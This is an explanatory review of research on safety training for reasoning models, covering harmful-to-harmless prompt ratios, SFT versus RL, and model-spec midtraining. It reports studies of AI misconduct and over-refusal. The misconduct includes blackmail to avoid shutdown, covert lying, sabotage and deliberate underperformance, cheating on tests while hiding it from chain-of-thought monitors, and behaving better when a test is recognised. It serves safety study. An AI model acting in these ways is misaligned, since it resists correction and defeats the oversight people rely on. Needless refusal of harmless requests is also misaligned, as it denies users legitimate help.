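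*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) isolated the effect of suspicious-looking prompts by keeping the harmful training examples the same and adding an equal number of harmless ones framed as attacks. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and the rate for plain harmless prompts fell by more than half. But attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

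The quality of the harmful examples also matters. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into ordinary training on school mathematics, and more safety data usually meant more over-refusal. A few examples from Aegis made the models much safer, but adding more from BeaverTails made them less safe, which the researchers attribute to noise in that dataset.

### What a ratio can settle

The share of harmful prompts also depends on whether a developer counts only the safety prompts or the whole RL mixture. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety RL with one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones, so 83% of the safety prompts are harmful, close to the most cautious setting in TARS. But safety prompts have a weight of only 5% in the overall RL mixture. If the other tasks are harmless, harmful prompts make up about 4% of the total. Copying the 1:5 ratio without the other tasks would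 raise that share to 83%.

Within one training recipe, changing the share of harmless prompts mostly trades safety against compliance. Other changes can improve that tradeoff. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, enlarging the dataset from 500 to 3,000 examples cut the 7-billion-parameter student's over-refusal from 71.6% to 2.4%, while harmful responses rose only from 7.2% to 10.4%. Enlarging Beam from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters on the same data cut over-refusal by a relative 48.7% and lowered its pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

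The reward can also make a difference. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, by two of the TARS researchers, kept a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts but rewarded the trace and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the model was rewarded more for exploring harmful ideas in its trace, up to a limit, and for ending with a safe answer. The paper combines the share of attacks resisted, $s$, and the share of harmless prompts answered, $c$, as $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$. Its model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a reproduction of TARS-style training with the same prompts and starting model. Lopsided models can score fairly high on this measure, since one that refused everything would get 0.71. As with ReSA, a company would also have to hide the traces.

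The trade-off can disappear across models from different developers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests ($r=-0.032$). A model that refuses many harmless requests may therefore just be worse trained, and changing the share of harmless prompts in its training data would not fix that.

Once the rest of the recipe is fixed, the best ratio depends on who will use the model and what its mistakes would cost. In STAR-1, the harmless examples gained 9.2 points of compliance for 3.7 points of safety. Suppose a service receives $k$ borderline harmless requests for every harmful one, and an unsafe answer does $u$ times as much damage as a needless refusal. If the test results carried over to the service, adding the examples would be worthwhile when

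$$0.092\,k>0.037\,u,\quad\text{or about}\quad u<2.5\,k$$

A writing assistant for crime novelists might receive 100 borderline requests for every harmful one, so the examples would help unless an unsafe answer was at least 250 times as bad as a refusal. For a chatbot that answers questions about dangerous pathogens, an unsafe answer could easily be worse than that, so the developer might reasonably leave the examples out.

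## Whether supervised training must come before reinforcement learning

TARS and deliberative alignment both start with SFT on reasoning traces and then move to RL. The traces may come from an unsuitable teacher, and training on them can lower the model's general ability or make it refuse too much. Going straight to RL would avoid many of these problems. The usual objection is that RL can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so a first round of SFT, called a cold start or warm-up, has to introduce the behaviour.

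### What RL needs from the starting model

GRPO, the algorithm in TARS, learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a response shows a certain behaviour, and the model shows it with probability $p$. A group of $n$ responses teaches the model something only if some of them show the behaviour and others don't. The probability of such a mixed group is

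$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If each response earns the reward with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight responses earns it is 97% for $p=0.36$ but only 8% for $p=0.01$. At $p=0$, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) argues from runs on mathematics, search and programming tasks that RL sharpens a model's abilities but doesn't expand them, and advises readers to do SFT first.

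Refusal is usually more common than that. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student responds safely to about 36% of StrongREJECT requests before any safety training, so RL would have both safe and unsafe responses to compare on many of them. But 36% is an average, and the model nearly always complies with some requests. For those, RL would have few safe responses to compare with the unsafe ones.

An ordinary chat model, by contrast, refuses often enough but doesn't write reasoning traces. If it never wrote the markers around a trace, all eight of its responses would earn zero because of the format score in TARS, however safe they were. SFT solves this, but an instruction in the prompt can too. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero, whose prompt described the format, learned to reason through RL without SFT first.

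### What SFT adds to OpenAI's method

OpenAI compared four versions of its training: no safety training, SFT only, RL only, and both. Guan and colleagues concluded that both stages contribute.

SFT taught OpenAI's starting model the content of the safety policies. The model already wrote long traces, so it didn't need SFT to learn the format. Without SFT, it would have to infer the rules from its RL scores, the kind of indirect learning that deliberative alignment was meant to replace. A developer with no detailed policy to teach would lose less by skipping SFT.

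In a similar comparison, *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images as well as text, to check its answers against a safety policy and revise them. Before this training, the model's average safety rate across three jailbreaks was 43.9%. SFT alone raised it to 90.2%, and RL alone raised it to 81.6%.

One jailbreak, MML-M, accounts for the whole difference. RL alone reached only 59.5% on it, compared with 90.5% for SFT alone and 97.0% for both. If the averages give the three jailbreaks equal weight, RL alone must have averaged about 93% on the other two, slightly more than the 90% for SFT alone. These figures suggest that RL works well without SFT on some attacks and fails badly on others, although the paper calls both stages indispensable. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) also concludes that training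 a tool-using Qwen3-8B model requires both a supervised warm-up and RL.

### Light and heavy SFT in TARS

Kim and colleagues asked how much SFT a model should get before RL. They took 1,000 harmful prompts, 400 from WildJailbreak and 300 each from Aegis and another safety dataset, SafeEdit. R1 answered each prompt four times. After removing responses with empty traces, they had about 3,600 examples.

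They did not require these responses to be perfectly safe, because RL would correct the model's behaviour later. The examples only had to show what reasoning about such requests looks like. In one, R1 refuses to explain how to steal wallets. In another, the user asks for the best way to beat up someone bigger and stronger, and R1 starts giving advice on conflicts with larger people.

The light version of SFT made three passes through the examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, or about 675 updates in batches of 16. The heavy version made six passes at $1\times10^{-4}$. It produced strong safety reasoning but left RL less room to improve the model. When Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in RL, models that began with heavy SFT covered a narrower range of trade-offs between safety and compliance, and models that began with light SFT reached better ones.

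They attribute this to the variety of a lightly trained model's traces, which are long and wandering and reach different conclusions. RL therefore has a wider range of responses to reinforce, especially on harmless prompts. Suppose the lightly trained model refuses a suspicious-looking harmless prompt 70% of the time and the heavily trained one refuses it 99% of the time. By the formula above, 94% of the lightly trained model's groups of eight would contain both a refusal and an answer, compared with 8% of the heavily trained model's. It could then be much easier to teach the lightly trained model to answer through RL.

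The light SFT also made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts and slightly improved its safety, even though all the training prompts were harmful. Most of the later gain in safety came from RL, which also made the model somewhat less helpful.

The experiment changed the learning rate and the number of passes together, so it can't show which one caused the damage. The result is still a good reason to keep the cold start light. But the experiment had no version without SFT, so it isn't evidence that a model needs a cold start.

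### The warm-up test in SAVeR²

*SAVeR²* tests the effect of removing SFT more directly, by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with and without SFT and keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. The table shows the reward during RL.

| RL step | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 |
| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 |

The model with the warm-up led by 0.33 in reward at step 20, but by only 0.17 at step 100. The model without it had nearly the same reward at step 100 as the other had at step 20, so on this evidence the warm-up saves time. The final difference is unknown, because training could run for up to 160 steps and the gap might have narrowed further.

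A higher training reward also doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Part of the reward is for naming the risks explicitly in the trace, which the warm-up examples show the model how to do. The comparison doesn't test the models on attacks or harmless prompts, so the model without a warm-up could be just as safe but describe the risks less thoroughly.

The choice of model matters too. According to the paper's settings, the warm-up is one pass through 100 examples in batches of 128, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which would be a single, very small update. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model's safety rate on plain StrongREJECT requests is 32.9% before training and 89.5% in the row labelled "SFT", which appears to be the model after its warm-up. The rate rises only from 52.1% to 56.9% for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 76.7% to 77.3% for the 14-billion one. The researchers therefore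 tested the warm-up on the model that SFT had changed by far the most, and a larger model might do almost as well without it.

### RL on models that already reason

Jia and colleagues ran RL on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and Qwen3-8B, and describe no safety SFT beforehand. They used STAR-1's prompts but not its traces. A general preference model, which predicts which responses people would like, scored the trace and answer together. The table compares the results with SFT on the full STAR-1 examples. GPQA and AIME 2024 scores are percentages.

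| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 7B: none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B: SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B: RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B: SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B: RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL alone was at least as good as SFT on both safety tests for both models. Its advantage in general ability is less certain. The 7-billion-parameter student's 2.7-point lead with RL on AIME 2024 is less than one of the test's 30 problems, and Qwen3-8B's GPQA score with RL was the lowest of its three.

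The models could reason about safety without being shown any safety traces in this training. In one example, a user wants to do "something bad" to a classmate who had wished them dead, but doesn't want to hurt her badly. The RL-trained student notes that the user may feel hurt, decides not to suggest anything harmful, and recommends talking to a friend or counsellor. Before RL, the student presumably wrote such traces occasionally, which is enough for RL to reinforce them.

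However, AIR-Bench counts refusals, all of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, and Jia and colleagues did not test over-refusal. A model that had only become more likely to refuse would also have scored better. When Kim and colleagues ran RL on harmful prompts alone and rewarded only safety, their model collapsed into short refusals. A preference model penalises unhelpful refusals, which may have prevented this for Jia and colleagues, but only a test on harmless prompts could confirm that.

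DeepSeek's student model had already learned to reason through SFT on R1's responses. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning model can skip SFT on safety data, but not that RL can work without any SFT.

### Certainty at "wait" and "but"

Jia and colleagues suggest that RL works better because it makes the model more decisive about harmful requests without making it more rigid in mathematics. To test this, they measured entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model gives token $j$ the probability $p_{t,j}$ at position $t$, the entropy is

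$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log_2 p_{t,j}$$

The result is in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight has 3 bits.

The researchers studied the words "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", where a trace often changes direction. They took passages containing these words from the untrained 7-billion-parameter student's reasoning and fed the same passages to all three versions of the model, so that the measurements would not depend on the text each version generated.

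| Training | Harmful requests (AttaQ) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.09 | 3.00 |

On harmful requests, both kinds of training made the model more certain. If only two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.24 would mean that the model gave one of them a probability of 96%, and 0.09 would mean about 99%. On mathematics, the untrained model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 8.7 equally likely tokens. SFT reduced this to 6.6 and RL only to 8.0. According to Jia and colleagues, RL suppresses unsafe reasoning but still lets the model explore different solutions to a mathematics problem.

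The measurements are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Entropy measures only how certain a model's predictions are, so a model that consistently helped with crimes would also have low entropy. SFT and RL differ by only 0.03 bits on harmful requests, and this was measured in only one model. The link to mathematical ability is also weak. The paper connects SFT's lower entropy with worse reasoning, but the SFT model did slightly better than the untrained one on AIME 2024, the test that supplied the problems. It did worse only on other tests, such as GPQA.

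The mathematics result fits what Kim and colleagues found with heavy SFT. If SFT makes a model less likely to produce alternatives, more SFT would leave RL with fewer to compare. Measuring entropy after light and heavy SFT would be a simple way to check this.

### Whether the starting model decides it

Experiments that tried RL without safety SFT only partly support the rule that chat models need a cold start and reasoning models don't. The starting models in two studies suggest this rule, since TARS began with a chat model that did not write traces, while Jia and colleagues began with models that did.

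| Study | Starting model | Already wrote traces? | RL without safety SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B student, Qwen3-8B | Yes | Slightly safer than SFT alone |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek 1.5B student | Yes | Lower training reward than with a warm-up |
| ASCL | Qwen3-8B and two other sizes | Yes | Safety gap of more than 10% |
| *Think-Reflect-Revise* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | Less safe than SFT alone, mainly on one attack |
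| Jin and colleagues (CADA) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No, but the prompt asked for an analysis | Safer than SFT alone |

CADA is the clearest exception among chat models. RL without any prior SFT on safety traces protected Llama-3-8B better than SFT on case-based traces did. Because the prompt included an instruction to analyse each request, the model produced reasoned refusals that RL could reward from the start.

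*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* reports the exception among reasoning models. It tested RL without the SFT stage or the searchable rules and found a safety gap of more than 10% at all three model sizes. The paper concludes that RL with a carefully designed reward is not enough. But its RL data were mostly harmless prompts, which suited a model that had become too cautious after SFT. They would suit a model that skipped SFT and complies too often poorly, so the gap may come from the data rather than the missing SFT.

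Whether SFT needs to come first depends on what the starting model lacks. If the model doesn't already reason before answering, a prompt or a light round of SFT can get it to do so. If it has to follow detailed policies, it needs some way to learn them. If it already reasons and sometimes refuses, RL can probably start without SFT, though training may take longer and may fail on attacks that the model almost never resists.

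A developer can also supply the missing behaviour during RL rather than in a separate stage. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) adds safe reference responses to GRPO, to help when the model's own responses give it too little to compare. These examples helped even a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, raising its share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7% and cutting its average error on safety tests from 5.2% to 2.4%. The model then refused 14.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, but two further changes to the training cut that to 1.2%.

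*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examines how much RL adds after SFT. The researchers used Gemini's usual SFT data to train versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the production versions. For these two models, SFT seems to account for most of the safety behaviour that the tests measure. The experiment doesn't show whether RL could have produced the same behaviour, since it had no version with RL alone, and the later stages of Gemini's training may have been aimed mainly at other abilities.

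## Tests beyond harmful requests: agents and covert misconduct

In almost all the tests so far, a user asks for something harmful and the model should refuse. But models also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a code editor, and an agent can do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tells its agent to get its quarterly accounts through an automatic check by five o'clock, and the accounts fail. The agent could report the failure, or it could quietly change a figure. The request is harmless, so a model that has only learned to recognise harmful requests may never check its own conduct.

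Anthropic found this gap in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for these models consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used models for chat. In one experiment, the researchers kept the harmful requests in the RL training unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Its behaviour in the agent scenarios then improved faster. The model had probably learned to link safe behaviour with situations that look like a chat. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows that frontier models still misbehave when acting as agents, including by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

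### Training o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study that applied deliberative alignment to a model's own conduct. They wanted to reduce scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Models at the time did not scheme consistently, so the study measured covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Examples include lying to a user, secretly breaking a rule and intentionally doing badly on a test.

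The policy for this training is at most a page long. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The policy allows no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or arguments about the greater good.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described the training in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The production versions of o3 and o4-mini went through the two stages of deliberative alignment. For SFT, the researchers kept only attempts in which the model acted openly and reasoned from the policy in its trace.

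In the main training tasks, the model could not finish without secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and explain the conflict. A second set of tasks looked almost identical but had an honest solution. These kept the model from learning to refuse everything, much as harmless prompts do in ordinary safety training.

The tests covered many more kinds of misconduct than the training, including sabotage and exploiting how a task is scored. Other researchers built these tests separately, and they included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

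Researchers spent days reading the traces of suspicious attempts, and these rates count only those in which the model had clearly decided to deceive. This count would have fallen even if the training had only stopped the models from writing such decisions down. However, in every environment, researchers can also judge an attempt from the model's action alone. Hobbhahn estimated that a less strict count would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the relative reduction about the same.

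OpenAI found a smaller effect in its Chat Deception test, which uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. For example, a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the methods differ, but the Chat Deception result is probably a better guide to everyday use.

In some of the remaining failures, the model reasoned as if it had never learned the policy. In others, it cited the rule against lying and then lied. Occasionally it invented a rule requiring it to lie. Hobbhahn thought this resembled motivated reasoning: earlier training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks, so it looked for a reason why this particular lie was acceptable.

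The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* describes two further experiments that tested how robust the safety training was. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The safety training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they continued to train a safety-trained model purely for performance. Its covert actions increased again, and it referred to the policy less often.

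### Models that recognise a test

A model could do well on these tests by learning not to deceive anyone, or by learning to be honest only when a situation looks like a test of honesty. The second would help far less in real use.

The traces show some of this second habit. In about 2% of cases before the training, o3's trace included an explicit remark that someone was testing its alignment or honesty. After the training, the figure was about 5% for both models. The researchers also edited the traces, and covert actions became more common when they removed such remarks and less common when they added them.

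For o3, explicit remarks about being tested rose by roughly 3 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every additional case of recognition had prevented a covert action, this would explain less than a quarter of the fall. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the study did not measure that directly.

Safety training isn't the main cause of test recognition. In another OpenAI model, RL for general abilities raised the rate of recognition from 2% to 20.6% without any safety training. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly after the study, Apollo measured a rate of 54% by its strictest definition and 80% by a slightly looser one. When a model mentions the test in most cases, a low rate of misconduct is weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

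### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to make good behaviour carry over to new situations by adding a midtraining stage before SFT. Midtraining continues a model's original training on ordinary documents rather than conversations. Here, language models wrote the documents as memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies. The documents discuss a model spec, a written description of how the model should behave, and explain the reasons behind it.

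In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were first trained on different documents about a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One set explained the preference by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the preference itself from the same chats. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The chats fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one the model extended to new subjects.

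For the main experiment, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then tested two 32-billion-parameter models as a company's email agent. The agent learns from the emails that the company may replace it, and it could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

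Li and colleagues compared midtraining with two baselines, both using SFT on short conversations that followed the spec. One baseline's conversations included reasoning traces, like the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, and the other's had only answers. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent took a harmful action. The columns marked "retest" are from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), who retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

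| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retest | Qwen3-32B | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| SFT with reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Midtraining, then SFT with reasoning | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

Midtraining greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning data alone had already removed most of the misconduct, and midtraining lowered the rate by only another 3.3 points in the retest.

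Midtraining followed by SFT with reasoning gave the lowest rates. But on both models, midtraining followed by SFT on answers alone also gave lower rates than SFT with reasoning and no midtraining. The likely explanation is that a trace in a short conversation gives the reasons that apply to that conversation, which may be of little use to an agent that finds out it is about to lose its job. The midtraining documents explain the general principle, and SFT on answers then teaches the model to act on it, so the model can work out the reasoning for a new case.

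The models' traces fit this account. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that traces from models without midtraining often justified harm by citing urgency or self-preservation. After midtraining, the traces identified the model's own bias towards self-preservation and expressed acceptance of human oversight. The midtraining documents also had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both in the same text.

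Part of the advantage may also come from the amount of training text, since midtraining added 41 million tokens about a subject close to the test. When Li and colleagues increased the SFT data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, reasoning data alone eventually caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. For that model, midtraining may just achieve the same result with about a tenth as many reasoning examples.

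The comparison also left out RL for both methods, though RL is half of deliberative alignment. Midtraining normally comes before a model learns to chat, but the agent tests used models that could already chat. One of the researchers explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that they wanted to see whether the method helped production models.

### How long the effect of midtraining lasts

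A few bad examples can undo much of the benefit. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the SFT data with responses that violated the spec, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate was 65% with the same mixture. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model was as likely to cause harm as the original model. Qwen3-32B was much less affected and returned to its original rate only with 80% bad examples.

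OpenAI got a negative result with other documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes midtraining a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose to behave well. After training for reasoning, the model did no better on agent tests, on average, than one without midtraining or one trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, it did worse than the model trained on documents about bad behaviour.

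At Anthropic, however, the effect of training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of Claude's intended character, lasted through RL. The results may differ because of the later training. Anthropic's RL was meant to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of its documents. Li and colleagues had found that midtraining was much less effective without SFT on good behaviour, so OpenAI's documents may have needed similar examples to be effective. OpenAI's documents also described AI systems in general, not the intended behaviour of the model trained on them.

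### Obeying a text and having good aims

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that deliberative alignment can correct mistakes about the rules in a model with good goals but can't give a model good goals. He compares it to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations, which is good advice if the person wants the right thing and the manual describes it accurately. He thinks the extra care only helps a badly aligned model do the wrong thing, and that deception would stop only to the extent that a written rule forbids it.

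OpenAI and Apollo wrote a general rule against deception, and their models applied it to many situations unlike the training tasks, which answers part of the objection. But the remaining failures are what Mowshowitz would predict. A model that cites the rule against lying and then lies has learned the rule but doesn't follow it, and the hidden sabotage goal survived training on the policy.

Another reply is that training can teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI had a chance to do something unethical and didn't. This lowered its misconduct rate in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. This discussion was in the visible responses because the researchers had turned off the model's separate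 reasoning mode.

They then got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which the AI faces no temptation. Instead, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a careful answer. The advice data also improved behaviour in a broader assessment. The broader result matters because training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

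Explaining rules also makes a model less likely to misuse them. After midtraining on a spec with five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. For instance, it could treat its own deletion as an irreversible act that the rules forbade. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the five rules reduced it to 2%.

Yet a model can learn the reasons and still not act on them. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They midtrained one model on a charter for sharing the work fairly, which never mentions cost. After SFT on cases where the fairest crew was also the cheapest, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the fairest crew was not the cheapest. When 164 of the 8,192 SFT examples favoured profit instead, it followed the charter in only 13% of those cases.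 In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

In a related experiment, a model trained with RL quoted the charter in its reasoning trace and then picked the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Training on reasons improves behaviour in situations well beyond the training examples, so Mowshowitz's comparison with a manual is too narrow for the newer methods. But the fact that a model can state good reasons is poor evidence that it acts on them.

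### Whether training on reasoning spoils it as evidence

Researchers in the OpenAI and Apollo study could distinguish lies from mistakes because they read the reasoning traces. Training on safety reasoning data could make this harder, because a model that is shown good traces might learn to write them whatever it goes on to do. OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* warns of a similar effect. When OpenAI penalised a model for thinking about cheating, the model still cheated but hid its intention, so the company recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

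In deliberative alignment, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the reward model during RL, so the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good. The training against covert actions did the same. But SFT teaches the model to copy the chain of thought, and in the covert-action study the researchers had also chosen examples for their reasoning. Hobbhahn acknowledged that this puts some pressure on the chain of thought. Midtraining followed by SFT on answers alone avoids copying chains of thought, which is another reason it is of interest.

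Traces can be hard to use as evidence even without safety training. Before the training against covert actions, some of o3's traces were already full of words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in odd places. Hobbhahn suspected that earlier RL had rewarded brevity, but the longest trace was still about the length of *Macbeth*. Sometimes o3 considered many possibilities and then took an action that didn't clearly follow from any of them.

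Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October, propose training models to write traces from which a monitor can predict what they will do. The model writes $n$ traces and answers to the same prompt. For trace $t_i$ and answer $y_i$, the reward is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log\pi(y_i\mid x,t_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i\mid x,t_k)\right)\right]$$

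where $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. The reward is high when the answer is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. With two traces, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the part in brackets is $\log(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$. If the probability is 0.5 after both, the trace reveals nothing about the answer and the reward is zero.

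Training uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one. The method caps the reward for traces that are already informative, which focuses training on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given trace. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code that determines its answers but that no reader understands.

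The researchers tested this training on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Before the new training, it denied 55.6% of real defects, and a monitor reading the traces caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied 24.5% of real defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The improvement was less complete for a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests without revealing it. Its cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, but the monitor still caught only 37.4% of the remaining cases, up from 1.4% before the training.

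The method also helped DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model, whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a monitor used partial traces to predict whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The traces became shorter, so the improvement didn't come from having more text to read.

These results show that training can make reasoning more informative as well as less informative. But none of the damage that Anwar and colleagues repaired came from SFT on safety reasoning data. They also haven't shown whether the improvement would persist after further training or in a model that actively tries to evade its monitor. Extending the method to agents would take a lot of compute, because it has to score alternative continuations of long tasks.

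## Settings chosen by hand, and an attempt to compute some of them

Every experiment so far depends on settings chosen by hand, such as the learning rate, the number of training examples and the reward for a refusal in RL. The table lists the main settings from Wang and colleagues (STAR-1), Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua, Kim and colleagues (TARS), Jin and colleagues (CADA) and the teacher comparison in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. It also includes *SAVeR²*, a November 2026 method that calculates some of its settings. The KL weight is the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty in RL.

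| Training | Data | Learning rate | Passes | Filter, reward and other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, SFT | 1,000 examples | $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 10 out of 10 on all three criteria |
| Tsinghua, SFT | 1,000 safety and 100 harmless examples | $5\times10^{-6}$ | – | ReasoningShield must judge the response safe |
| Teacher comparison, SFT | Filtered responses to about 41,000 prompts | – | – | Llama Guard filter; LoRA with $r=32$, $\alpha=64$ |
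| TARS, SFT | About 3,600 examples | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 3 | Removes only empty traces |
| TARS, RL | 2,000 prompts | $10^{-6}$ | 3 | Full reward if harm is rated below 0.1; KL weight 0.001 |
| CADA, RL | 500 requests | $2\times10^{-6}$ or $5\times10^{-6}$ | 1 | Rewards of −1, 0 and 1; KL weight 0.01 |
| SAVeR², SFT warm-up | 100 examples | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | Fixed sequence of steps in every trace |
| SAVeR², RL | 1,000 to 15,000 examples, depending on model size | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Up to 160 updates, or 500 for the largest model | Four rewards with equal weights; KL weight 0.001 or 0.01 |

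The learning rates differ by a factor of 30 and the KL weights by a factor of 10. Some of this variation is reasonable, since the best learning rate depends on the model, the batch size and the kind of training. But the papers report testing alternatives for only a few of the values.

### The learning-rate test

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, using three of their datasets. With all three, $5\times10^{-6}$ gave the lowest attack success rate or close to it.

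At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model reasoned slightly better but was much less safe, presumably because it had barely learned from the examples. Rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ also made it less safe, and its reasoning got much worse. A developer therefore can't tell from a weak safety result alone whether to raise or lower the rate.

The best rate for safety sometimes caused the most over-refusal, up to 12% of the harmless test prompts. Zhang and colleagues called this acceptable.

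They ran the test on only one model because of limited computing resources, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the rate. If they chose it using the same tests they report, their final scores are slightly better than they would be on new tests. The best rate also depends on the number of updates, so $5\times10^{-6}$ isn't a safe default for other datasets.

### SAVeR²'s four rewards

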